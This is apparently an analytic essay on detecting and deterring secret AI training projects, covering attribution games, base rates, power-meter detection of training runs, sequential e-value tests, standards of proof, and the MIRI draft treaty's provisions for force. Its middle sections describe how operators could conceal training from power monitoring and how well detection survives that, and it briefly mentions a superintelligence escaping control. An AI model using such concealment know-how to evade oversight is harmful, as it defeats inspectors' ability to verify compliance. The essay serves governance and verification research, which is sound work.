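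The defender in the model does not know for certain that an attack has happened, but it does know that any attack had only one author, so greater suspicion of one country means less suspicion of the others. This does not hold for AI projects if states decide separately whether to build and evidence from one data centre concerns only that data centre. Aggression then no longer spreads from one attacker to the next, and the harm in the Iranian example disappears, as does the benefit of ignoring attacks that the defender cannot attribute. These effects would return if investigators found a training run on rented machines in several countries and could not tell who was paying for it.

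The benefit of fewer false alarms remains even with a single suspect, but better detection can still lead to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an example involving the United States and North Korea. At first, the only signal is an apparent attack from North Korean servers, which appears after 75% of real attacks and 25% of the time when there has been none. Once both sides have adjusted to each other, North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in only a quarter of attacks, but when they do, they are certain North Korea is responsible. When they see the old signal without the snippet, a false alarm now seems more likely, so the United States retaliates half as often. North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

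A government that occasionally gets conclusive evidence about AI projects, perhaps from an insider, might similarly start to discount weaker evidence that used to be enough. Builders who noticed this would have less to fear. A defender can partly solve the problem by committing in advance to respond more firmly to its clearest signals. But Baliga and colleagues find that the defender should sometimes respond less to weak signals, because successful deterrence leaves fewer real attacks, so a larger share of those signals are false alarms.

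### Two violators among 200 sites

If a restraint regime works, there are few violators, and most of what its inspectors examine is innocent. How far they can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, which is the share of sites in violation, estimated before considering evidence about any particular site.

Suppose they monitor 200 data centres, of which two are in violation. They have a test that flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and 9.9 of the 198 innocent sites, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

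probability of a violation, given a flag = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Detecting every violator would raise the probability that an alarm is correct to only 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 90%. When nearly everyone is innocent, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, as long as the test detects most violators.

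| Sites | In violation | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 200 | 20 | 5% | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |

Whether 15% or even 90% is enough to act on depends on what the inspectors' governments propose to do.

More basically, real inspectors would not know how many violators there were. With the 5% test, they should expect about 12 flags if there are two violators and 10 if there are none. A difference that small could easily be chance, so they could not tell from the number of flags whether there were any violators. Base rates matter after a cyberattack too. If there were 200 suspects and one culprit, a flag from the same test would be right only 8% of the time, though the investigators would at least know that there was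 a culprit.

The number of candidates grows quickly as the size of a dangerous project shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. For facilities above a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. The last row of the table shows how a very good test performs with that many candidates. Millions of ordinary buildings use a similar amount of electricity.

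Smaller sites also offer weaker clues. A clue is useful to the extent that it is more common at the sites inspectors are looking for than elsewhere. A 10,000-chip data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but produces so much heat that it may need a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so if every 10,000-chip data centre had one, a tower would be about 33 times as common among them as among ordinary buildings of that size. A 100-chip facility fits inside a 12-metre container and can use packaged air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have. Seeing that equipment would at best slightly more than double the odds that a building is a data centre.

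Inspectors could run a second test on every flagged site. If it were as accurate as the 90%-and-5% test and its errors were independent of the first test's, two flags would mean a 77% chance of a violation. But if both tests react to the same innocent machine, the second adds no evidence.

### Detecting training from the power supply

When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. They repeat this cycle about once a second. A meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect this cycle. Inspectors could install the meter themselves, so they would not have to trust the operator's staff or equipment.

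Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated five-minute recordings. Some represented a data centre devoted mainly to one large training run, and others represented one mostly running finished models for customers, with a few small training jobs in the background. The rhythm of a real run drifts because all the chips wait for the slowest one, and overheating or a congested network can slow a chip for anything from seconds to hours. A conventional method that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

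Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a frequency as it slowly changes. It detected between 96% and 100% of the large training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. They set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large run would cause a false alarm. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, which ordinary equipment can easily do.

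If inspectors took one such recording at each of the 200 sites, they could expect about two correct flags and two false ones. That is better than the 5% test, but a flag would still be correct only about half the time.

### Checking again without multiplying false alarms

A training run lasts for days or months, so inspectors don't have to judge it on a single five-minute recording. But repeated checks produce more false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a day would be 94%, so inspectors who accused sites after a single alarm would soon accuse all of them.

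Scientists make a similar mistake when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. One remedy is to fix the amount of data in advance, but inspectors would want to raise an alarm as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

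Ramdas and colleagues review a different solution, based on betting. A hypothetical sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that a site is innocent. Before each recording, the sceptic bets everything that the recording will look like training. If the site is innocent, the odds are fair and the sceptic makes no money on average. If the site is training a model, a sensible series of bets should make the dollar grow. The sceptic's winnings, which statisticians call an e-value, measure the evidence against innocence. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains e-values in the same way.

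The method relies on the theorem that, however long someone plays a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Inspectors can therefore check the player's total as often as they like and raise an alarm if it reaches $1,000, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

To apply this to the meter, Kimpson and colleagues compared each recording with 5,000 simulated recordings of innocent sites. The sceptic's money is multiplied by 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of simulated recordings that look at least as much like training as the real one. A recording that looks more like training than all 5,000 multiplies the money by about 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm. A recording in the middle of the range multiplies it by 0.71. At an innocent site, the sceptic would lose money on about three recordings out of four, and the occasional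 win would make up for these losses on average.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators who were trying to conceal their training. Most forms of concealment hardly affected the tracking method, so the researchers ran the day-long test only on the two most effective. Against one of these, the test flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six. The other hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Against it, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. In a small experiment with a real model, this second form of concealment nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

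The false-alarm limit for the whole run was 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is close enough to the limit that the excess could be due to chance. Watching for longer helps only if each recording contains at least a little information. It would have caught almost none of the 13% of runs that escaped detection, because their recordings looked so much like those of innocent sites that the sceptic's winnings did not grow on average.

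The limit also applies only to one continuous test at one site. Inspectors who started a new test every morning for a year would have a 31% chance of raising at least one false alarm at an innocent site. The probability that a site reaching $1,000 is guilty still depends on the base rate, so it is not necessarily 99.9%. With two violators among 200 sites, both using the best concealment, about 90% of alarms would be correct based on the day-long results, much as in the second row of the table.

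### Innocent machines with the same rhythm

That 90% depends on a real data centre behaving like the simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large training facility, because operators keep such data private. They based their model of training on published measurements, but they built their model of a data centre serving customers from descriptions of how such systems work, and have not checked it against real recordings. They cite a study on real hardware that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but it used a fast probe clamped to the power cables of a single chip. A meter on the whole building takes far fewer readings and measures many machines at once.

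The guarantee on false alarms depends on the same simulations. It also assumes that errors at an innocent site are independent from one recording to the next. A cooling system or a regular job whose rhythm resembles that of training could be mistaken for it in every recording for weeks, which would violate that assumption. The sceptic would keep winning bets, and the inspectors would become more confident in the wrong conclusion as they checked further.

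Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including a program unrelated to AI, a power controller and a stream of customer requests that arrived at regular intervals. More elaborate classifiers, which combined several features of each recording, classified each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. On a real chip, the researchers measured a slow oscillation that came from the chip's power management. Ordinary work such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions might also have a rhythm like that of training.

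A few of these innocent loads could undo most of the benefit of a low false-alarm rate. Suppose four of the 198 innocent sites run loads with the rhythm the test looks for, and the test flags all four. The inspectors would then have about six alarms, fewer than two of them correct, and the chance that a flagged site was in violation would fall from 90% to about 30%. Gravitational-wave astronomers handle a similar problem by keeping a list of frequencies that their own instruments produce. Inspectors could make such a list for each data centre, but they would need access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

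Even if inspectors were sure that a site was training a model, they would not know whether the model was dangerous. A restraint regime might allow small training runs or adjustments to existing models, and these can have a similar rhythm. Total electricity use would not settle how large a run was, either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an uncooperative operator could have done. At most, inspectors could use the meter readings to justify a closer look at the site.

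## The standard of proof for acting against a project

The standard of proof, meaning how probable an accusation must be before a government should respond, depends on the response. A flag that is right only 15% of the time is a poor reason to bomb a data centre, but it may be a good reason to ask to inspect it. Baliga and colleagues took the standard as given, and in their example Iran retaliated whenever it was at least 75% sure. But a government can work out a standard from what it would gain by being right and lose by being wrong.

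### Comparing a strike with a demand for inspection

Let p be the probability that a suspected project is guilty, meaning that it would produce a dangerous system if nobody stopped it. Let L be the loss that stopping it would avert, and e the chance that the response does stop it. The response costs K whether or not the target is guilty, and a further F if the target is innocent. F might include compensation, lost allies or a war with a country that had done nothing wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing if

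p·e·L > K + (1 − p)·F

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected cost. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold p*, the lowest probability of guilt at which the response is worth its cost:

p* = (K + F) ÷ (e·L + F)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, L is 100. A military strike stops a guilty project half the time (e = 0.5). It causes a loss of 20 whether or not the target is guilty, and a further 40 if the target is innocent, so its threshold is 60 ÷ 90, or about 67%. A demand for inspection works less often (e = 0.3), because a guilty government can refuse or hide the evidence. But it causes a loss of only 1, and a further 1 if the target is innocent, so its threshold is 2 ÷ 31, or about 6.5%.

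Passing 67% shows only that the strike is better than doing nothing. The government should also compare the two responses with each other.

| Probability of guilt | Net gain from the demand | Net gain from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −55.5 |
| 15% | 2.7 | −46.5 |
| 67% | 18.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 25.9 | 21.0 |
| 99% | 28.7 | 29.1 |

The strike is the better choice only if the probability that the project is guilty is above 98%. If the project is guilty, the strike gains 30 and the demand gains 29. If it is innocent, the strike loses 60 and the demand loses 2. Choosing the strike over the demand therefore risks losing an extra 58 to gain an extra 1.

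That 98% threshold depends heavily on how often the demand works. If it worked 32% of the time instead of 30%, it would be better than the strike even against a proven violator. If it worked only 10% of the time, the threshold would fall to 73%. A government can also make the demand first and strike only if it fails, provided that it can accept the delay.

Under the formula, good evidence also cannot justify a response that is too unlikely to work. If the builder probably has a second site, so that the strike has only a 20% chance of success, the threshold for striking rises to 100%. If the chance of success is below 20%, no amount of proof would make the strike worthwhile.

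Guilt, as defined here, combines several uncertain judgements. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a site is hiding a large training run, and 70% sure that such a run would produce something dangerous. The probability that both are true is 63%, so the evidence doesn't meet the threshold for a strike, even though the analysts are fairly confident in each judgement.

L means something different after a completed cyberattack. Retaliating against North Korea could not have restored Sony's computers, so the only benefit would have been deterring later attacks. The FBI could also wait for better evidence without the attack getting worse, and it took three and a half years to name Park Jin Hyok. An AI project may finish if a government waits that long to act.

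### The law on completed attacks

International law has no agreed standard of proof for blaming a state for a cyberattack. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, describes four standards that scholars have observed in use. "Beyond reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, leaves no room for rational doubt. "Clear and convincing evidence" makes a claim highly probable. A "preponderance of the evidence" is more persuasive than the evidence on the other side, which lawyers usually take to mean a probability above 50%. "Prima facie" evidence is only indicative, but it is enough unless somebody rebuts it.

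The choice of standard matters most for countermeasures and self-defence. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as disabling another state's servers, that a state takes to make a wrongdoer stop. Self-defence can include military force, but only in answer to an armed attack.

In a 2022 paper for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Jeremy Davis argued that the present standards of proof are out of proportion to the severity of the response. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, which reproduces Davis's overview, a state may not be mistaken about who deserves a countermeasure, so it must in effect be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A state acting in self-defence only has to be reasonable and may make honest errors, so the response that can kill people requires less proof. Davis proposes that the standard rise with the severity of the response, from a preponderance of the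 evidence for countermeasures to clear and convincing evidence for self-defence.

The formula supports the direction of this change, because a more harmful response needs a higher probability of guilt. But Davis's categories are coarse. A countermeasure that briefly blocks a server would need the same proof as one that disables a port. A state that acted whenever the probability of guilt was just above 50% would also hit the wrong country nearly half the time.

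Lawyers disagree about whether such a standard should exist. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group hold that international law sets no particular standard outside the courts. A state acts at its own risk, and if it blames the wrong country, its response may itself be unlawful. Under Davis's proposal, more of that risk would fall on the country wrongly accused. The Chinese members want a minimum standard but are not sure it can be clearly defined. Among governments, Estonia asks for reasonable but not absolute certainty, while Brazil argues that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. Still, Chen and colleagues report that most opinion favours some kind of sliding scale based on the severity of the response.

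Courts also ask for more proof when the accusation is worse. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to international law on cyber operations, likewise recommends greater confidence when the underlying breach is greater. In the formula, by contrast, a larger L lowers the threshold. The difference arises because a court judging a past crime cannot prevent it, so a graver charge mainly increases the harm of convicting the innocent. For people trying to stop an AI project, a graver danger increases both the harm of a false accusation and the harm of doing nothing.

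A standard of proof also means little if only the accuser can see the evidence. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes that any government publicly blaming another for a cyberattack should have to publish enough evidence for others to check or corroborate the claim. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted a legal standard because they consider public attribution a political decision. Eichensehr accepts that the decision to accuse publicly is partly political but argues that a state that does so should substantiate its claim. The distillation advisory of September 2026 would probably fail this test, since the agencies named companies and models without publishing the account records.

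The test would be even harder to pass for an unfinished project. After a cyberattack, private security companies often have their own samples of the malware and can check a government's account against them. They have no similar evidence for a secret training run. The government's evidence might be an intercept that it cannot safely publish.

### Neither a wrongful act nor an armed attack

Chen and colleagues note that countermeasures require an earlier wrongful act for which a state is responsible. No treaty forbids states from building superintelligence, so a rival that sabotaged a project under MAIM could not easily justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, however strong its evidence about the project. It could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or, in most cases, restricting exports, because these do not require a wrongful act by the target.

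A treaty would change this for the states that joined it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, has published a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Exceeding the limit would be a wrongful act even if the model turned out to be harmless, so the accuser would have to prove only that the run was too large.

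The same draft makes each state responsible for preventing forbidden work within its jurisdiction. Chen and colleagues explain that, under existing law, a government is not responsible for a private group's actions just because it funds, encourages or tolerates them. A government could therefore support a private AI laboratory and deny responsibility for its work, unless an agreement made failing to stop the laboratory a breach in itself.

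Self-defence fits no better. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long argued about whether a state may strike before the attack, and those who allow it usually require the attack to be imminent. In the classic statement of this requirement, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, finds that most arguments for acting early eventually rely on imminence, sometimes under another name.

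A training run with months to go is hard to describe as an imminent attack, but the law may be changing. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in the same Oxford handbook as Lubell's, concludes that views on when a state may first use force are still evolving, especially where terrorists or weapons of mass destruction are involved.

Some lawyers would call an attack imminent when a government has its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is some way off. This reading suits AI better, because a project might become impossible to stop well before it hurts anyone, for instance once its developers have stored copies of the model in several countries. But a government would have to know when the last chance was coming. Most outsiders misjudged how soon DeepSeek would catch up, even though they knew about it and could read its papers.

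Others would drop imminence. In defending the invasion of Iraq, the Hoover Institution published an argument that the proper test is "necessity", which depends partly on how large a threat is and how likely it is to come true. These two factors correspond closely to L and p. Necessity therefore suits slow-moving dangers, but it gives other governments less to check, since they can see whether an army has gathered on a border but not how a rival arrived at its estimate of L.

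### Waxman on weapons that might exist

A closely related debate concerns states that might be developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* (Waxman, 2009) starts from the fact that intelligence about such programmes is limited and will remain so.

In Waxman's account, the traditional view allows force only if the UN Security Council authorises it or a specific attack is imminent. A rival school gives states a broad right to pre-emptive self-defence. Waxman prefers a standard of "reasonable necessity", under which a state could act without the Security Council in a narrow set of cases. The state would have to satisfy an objective test, so its leaders' sincere belief that they were in danger would not be enough.

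Under this approach, governments must say how much certainty is reasonable. During the 2008 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama's team said it would not rule out force when intelligence was "good and defensible". Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, asked what that would mean in practice. In 1962 the United States could show the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waxman expects future evidence to look more like Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq, in which many circumstantial details suggested that Iraq probably had weapons but did not prove it. If states had to wait for near certainty, they could almost never act against a hidden programme.

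Waxman also argues that rules of evidence reflect choices about which risks to accept. The formula involves similar choices, since two governments that agree on p can still disagree about L or F. Leaving every decision to the Security Council would not remove the problem, because its members would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

Much of this applies to AI, but some of it transfers poorly. Waxman stresses that having or seeking a dangerous weapon is not by itself a legal ground for self-defence, because the state's intentions and the imminence of the threat also matter. A company with no hostile intent, which wants only to sell a useful product, could still endanger other countries by losing control of a superintelligence.

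An objective test also needs some agreement about what counts as dangerous. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their limits low for that reason. Two reasonable governments could agree on everything happening inside a data centre and still disagree about whether it was a threat.

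### "Credible evidence" in MIRI's draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft is meant to settle in advance when force is lawful. It describes the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party and invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. A party may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, forbidden work aimed at building or deploying superintelligence. These actions include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

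The draft does not define "credible evidence". The phrase seems to describe the quality of the evidence more than the probability of guilt. A government could therefore sincerely call a fairly accurate test's flag credible, even when violators are so rare that the flag is probably wrong.

The draft's wording also doesn't distinguish much between mild and severe responses. It allows a challenge inspection on "credible information", which is hardly different from the standard for a Protective Action, although the thresholds in the invented example were 6.5% for an inspection and 67% for a strike. The procedure is stricter for inspections, which require the consensus of an Executive Council, than for a Protective Action, which a single state may launch by itself and the Council reviews afterwards.

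Other conditions make up for some of this. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. In effect, the state must compare a strike with milder responses, which in the invented example raised the threshold for a strike from 67% to 98%. But the exception for emergencies is large, because a government that fears an AI project will often think it has little time. Scher and colleagues try to make waiting practical by giving an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from acting if it believes its security is at stake.

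The draft also forbids states from using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, seizing resources or changing a regime. A state that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It doesn't have to publish its evidence, so it could comply fully without meeting Eichensehr's standard. The Council can impose penalties if it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Its initial members would be the United States and China, which are also the states most capable of launching a large strike.

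An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same "credible evidence" clause but provided for a different review process. Its council would have had 15 members and would have reported on each action to a conference of all the parties. An attack by a great power would therefore have faced more outside scrutiny.

Both versions require the parties not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. If the parties kept that promise, K and F would fall, and so would the probability of guilt needed to justify a strike. But Article XII also covers projects on the territory of states outside the agreement, which would have made no such promise. An accused party might also deny that the action was "measured".

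### Anthropic's threshold for itself

Anthropic's safety policy also allows action on an expectation. One of its thresholds is AI that speeds up research enough to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This threshold is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reported that the company did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both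 can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic and MIRI have similar reasons for relying on expectations. A company that waited until it had observed a doubling would take precautions only after the acceleration had begun, and a government that waited for a finished superintelligence would be too late to prevent it. But a wrong forecast does much less harm when a company applies it to itself. Anthropic might spend money or lose time on precautions it didn't need. If a rival state made the same mistake under Article XII, it might bomb a laboratory. K and F are much smaller in the first case, so weaker evidence is enough.

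The company also knows far more about its own research than an outsider could. A developer has a reason to delay declaring the threshold met because doing so would hurt its own interests, whereas a rival has a reason to raise the alarm early because it gains if the developer slows down. A forecast that is good enough for Anthropic to act on might therefore deserve less trust if a competitor made it.

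### When the loss would be irreversible

The argument for a low standard starts from the size of L. A company can rebuild a data centre and a government can apologise and pay compensation, but nobody can undo human extinction. If L alone changes in the invented example, from 100 to 1,000, the threshold for a strike falls from 67% to 11%, and at 10,000 it is about 1.2%. Some experts cited by Scher and colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

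A low standard also gives builders less to gain from secrecy. The builder controls most of the evidence, so if a rival had to be nearly certain before responding, a competent violator could prevent a response just by leaving some doubt. For similar reasons, some lawyers have proposed that a state should have to prove its innocence when a cyberattack is launched from its networks, although Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law.

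The case for a low standard is persuasive for inspections, which are already worth demanding on quite weak evidence. It is less persuasive for strikes, because the threshold depends on the product e·L, and e, the chance that acting averts the loss, may be small for a strike. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the builders' knowledge, and they may be able to start again somewhere else. If a strike only delays them by a year, it averts the catastrophe only if someone uses that year well. If L is ten times as large but a strike is only a tenth as likely to avert it, the threshold goes back to 67%.

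### Pretexts, mistakes and escalation

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any suspicion will pass the test. At an L of 10,000, the threshold for a strike is 1.2%, barely higher than the 1% that applied to each of the 200 sites before anybody examined them. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's AI industry would only have to announce a very high estimate of the danger, and no other government could prove it wrong.

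Even a sincere government might count the costs selectively. F should include the harm to an innocent target, but the attacker does not suffer that harm directly. If the attacker sets F at 5 instead of 40, with L back at 100, its threshold falls from 67% to 45%. An attacker that expects to profit from the damage will have an even lower threshold.

A low standard also produces many mistakes when most suspects are innocent. Suppose L is 1,000, so that a strike requires only an 11% probability of a violation. The 5% test would then justify striking every flagged site, because each has a 15% chance of being in violation. On average, there would be about 12 strikes, ten of them on innocent sites. The formula treats each target separately, but the tenth mistaken strike would probably do more political damage than the first.

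Article XII adds a risk by letting any party act alone, which would leave the decision to whichever state was most alarmed. Suppose five states watch an innocent project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must strike. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 23%.

Escalation makes this worse, because the harm from a mistaken strike can grow along with the danger that the strike is meant to prevent. If the target is a nuclear power, a strike might start a war as disastrous as the AI project. If L and F are both 1,000 in the example, the threshold is 68%, almost the same as when L was 100 and F was 40. The large potential loss from the project no longer lowers the standard, because the potential loss from a mistaken strike is just as large.

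A guilty country can also retaliate, so K should include the expected harm from retaliation. If K then came to 500, with L at 1,000 and an even chance of success, the strike would be expected to do as much harm as it prevented. Its threshold would be 100%, so the government would have no reason to prefer it to doing nothing, even with conclusive proof of guilt.

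## The value of an early warning that may prove false

Investigators of a completed cyberattack can usually wait, because the harm is done and evidence accumulates. While the FBI was building its case against Park Jin Hyok, the same group robbed a bank and released WannaCry, giving investigators more code to compare. However, a late punishment may deter less.

A government that suspects that an AI project is under way also learns more by waiting. However, the project may finish in the meantime, and the government will then be unable to prevent it, even with good evidence.

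### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between a usable warning and the moment when action can no longer prevent the capability. A warning is usable if it is specific enough to act on. A general belief that some country is probably building something dangerous does not count, because it doesn't identify a site to inspect or a person to question.

Earlier warnings tend to be less reliable. In a hypothetical forbidden project that takes 18 months, the builders order chips in month 1, as many ordinary companies do. In month 10 they begin a large training run, which a meter on the power supply might detect. In month 16 an employee reports test results that show a dangerous skill, and in month 18 the builders store copies of the model in several countries. The chip order gives 17 months of warning but hardly any reason for suspicion. The employee's report is much better evidence, but it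 leaves only 2 months.

Suppose an investigation takes three months and organising a response takes another two. The government then has to start investigating by month 13, when its best evidence is a meter reading. If it waits for the employee's account, it has just enough time to respond but no time to check whether the employee is right.

A real government would not know that the deadline was month 18. It could only estimate the chance that the project would finish before the investigation did.

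### Investigating before a strike

Suppose a suspected state has refused to admit inspectors and a military strike is the only response left. With the invented numbers used earlier for the standard of proof, striking a guilty project gains 30 on average and striking an innocent one loses 60.

If the probability of guilt is 30%, striking at once is worth

0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 60 = −33

The government would do better to do nothing, which is worth zero. But suppose it can first carry out an investigation that correctly incriminates 90% of real projects and wrongly incriminates 5% of innocent ones, and that it strikes only if the result is incriminating. There is a 27% chance that the project is guilty and the investigation finds this out, and a 3.5% chance that an innocent project looks guilty. The position is now worth

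0.27 × 30 − 0.035 × 60 = +6

The investigation helps by preventing nearly all mistaken strikes. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 89%, well above the 67% at which a strike becomes better than doing nothing.

So far, the investigation has taken no time. Let q be the chance that a guilty project finishes during the investigation, unnoticed and beyond stopping. A strike would then avert nothing and lose its cost of 20, instead of gaining 30. The value of investigating first falls to

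0.27 × (30 − 50q) − 0.035 × 60 = 6 − 13.5q

This reaches zero when q is about 44%. Above that, the government should do nothing rather than investigate or strike at once. A short deadline makes the investigation less useful, but it doesn't make a 30% suspicion any stronger. Even if a guilty project were certain to finish first, investigating and then striking would lose 7.5 on average, compared with 33 for an immediate strike.

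Time pressure can justify an immediate strike when suspicion is already high.

| Suspicion at the start | Value of striking at once | Value of investigating first, with no risk of being late | Investigating stops being best when q reaches | Best choice after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −33 | +6 | 44% | Do nothing |
| 50% | −15 | +12 | 53% | Do nothing |
| 80% | +12 | +21 | 25% | Strike at once |
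| 95% | +25.5 | +25.5 | 0% | Strike at once |

If the initial probability of guilt is 95%, the investigation adds nothing even when there is plenty of time, because it would mistakenly clear too many guilty projects. It is also useless for this purpose if the initial probability is below 10%, since even an incriminating result would leave the probability of guilt under 67%.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the investigation and the chance that investigating alerts the builders. It also depends on an estimate of q that nobody can check, and officials who already favour a strike have a reason to say that time is short.

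### What a doubtful warning can still buy

A government usually has options besides a strike or an investigation. Most of them have small enough downsides to use on weak evidence, and several would improve its position in the example.

Closer monitoring may reveal that a project has already finished, and the government could then call off a strike that would achieve nothing. If the government were sure to notice that the project had finished, investigating first would be worthwhile until q reached 74%, instead of 44%. Satellites and informants already in place would also shorten any later investigation.

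If the government questions a developer privately, an innocent developer has a chance to explain before anyone damages its reputation. Private questions are riskier if the developer is guilty, because they reveal how much the government knows, and the developer may hide evidence or speed up the project.

Defensive preparation reduces the harm a finished system could do and does not require identifying the builder first, so it can be useful even if the warning named the wrong country. A hospital that repairs its software, for example, is safer from every hacker, including those no intelligence agency has heard of. Preparation is much less useful against a superintelligence that escapes its developers' control, since nobody knows what an adequate defence would look like.

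A reversible pause halts the project while the investigation continues. If q is 30%, the investigation in the example is worth about 2, and a pause that removed the time pressure would restore its value to 6. The pause is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than the difference of 4. But it works only if the builder agrees to stop or the government can compel it to, so it is of little use against a secret project abroad.

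### The encryption pause

In 2026 the US government asked several companies for such a pause in mathematical work that could help to break encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that this work was progressing unexpectedly fast. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

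VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A day later, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that all three had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google had almost stopped its own in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the NSA had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further research to a small team that worked closely with the agency.

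Attribution was easy here because the companies had reported themselves. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, so the government had a reason to want a pause even if it trusted the companies completely.

The companies had evidence as well as a forecast. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A weakness can make a code easier to break without making it breakable in practice, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers.

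Defensive preparation was therefore fairly straightforward. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to the newer encryption sooner. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials said there was no immediate threat, though researchers expected attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

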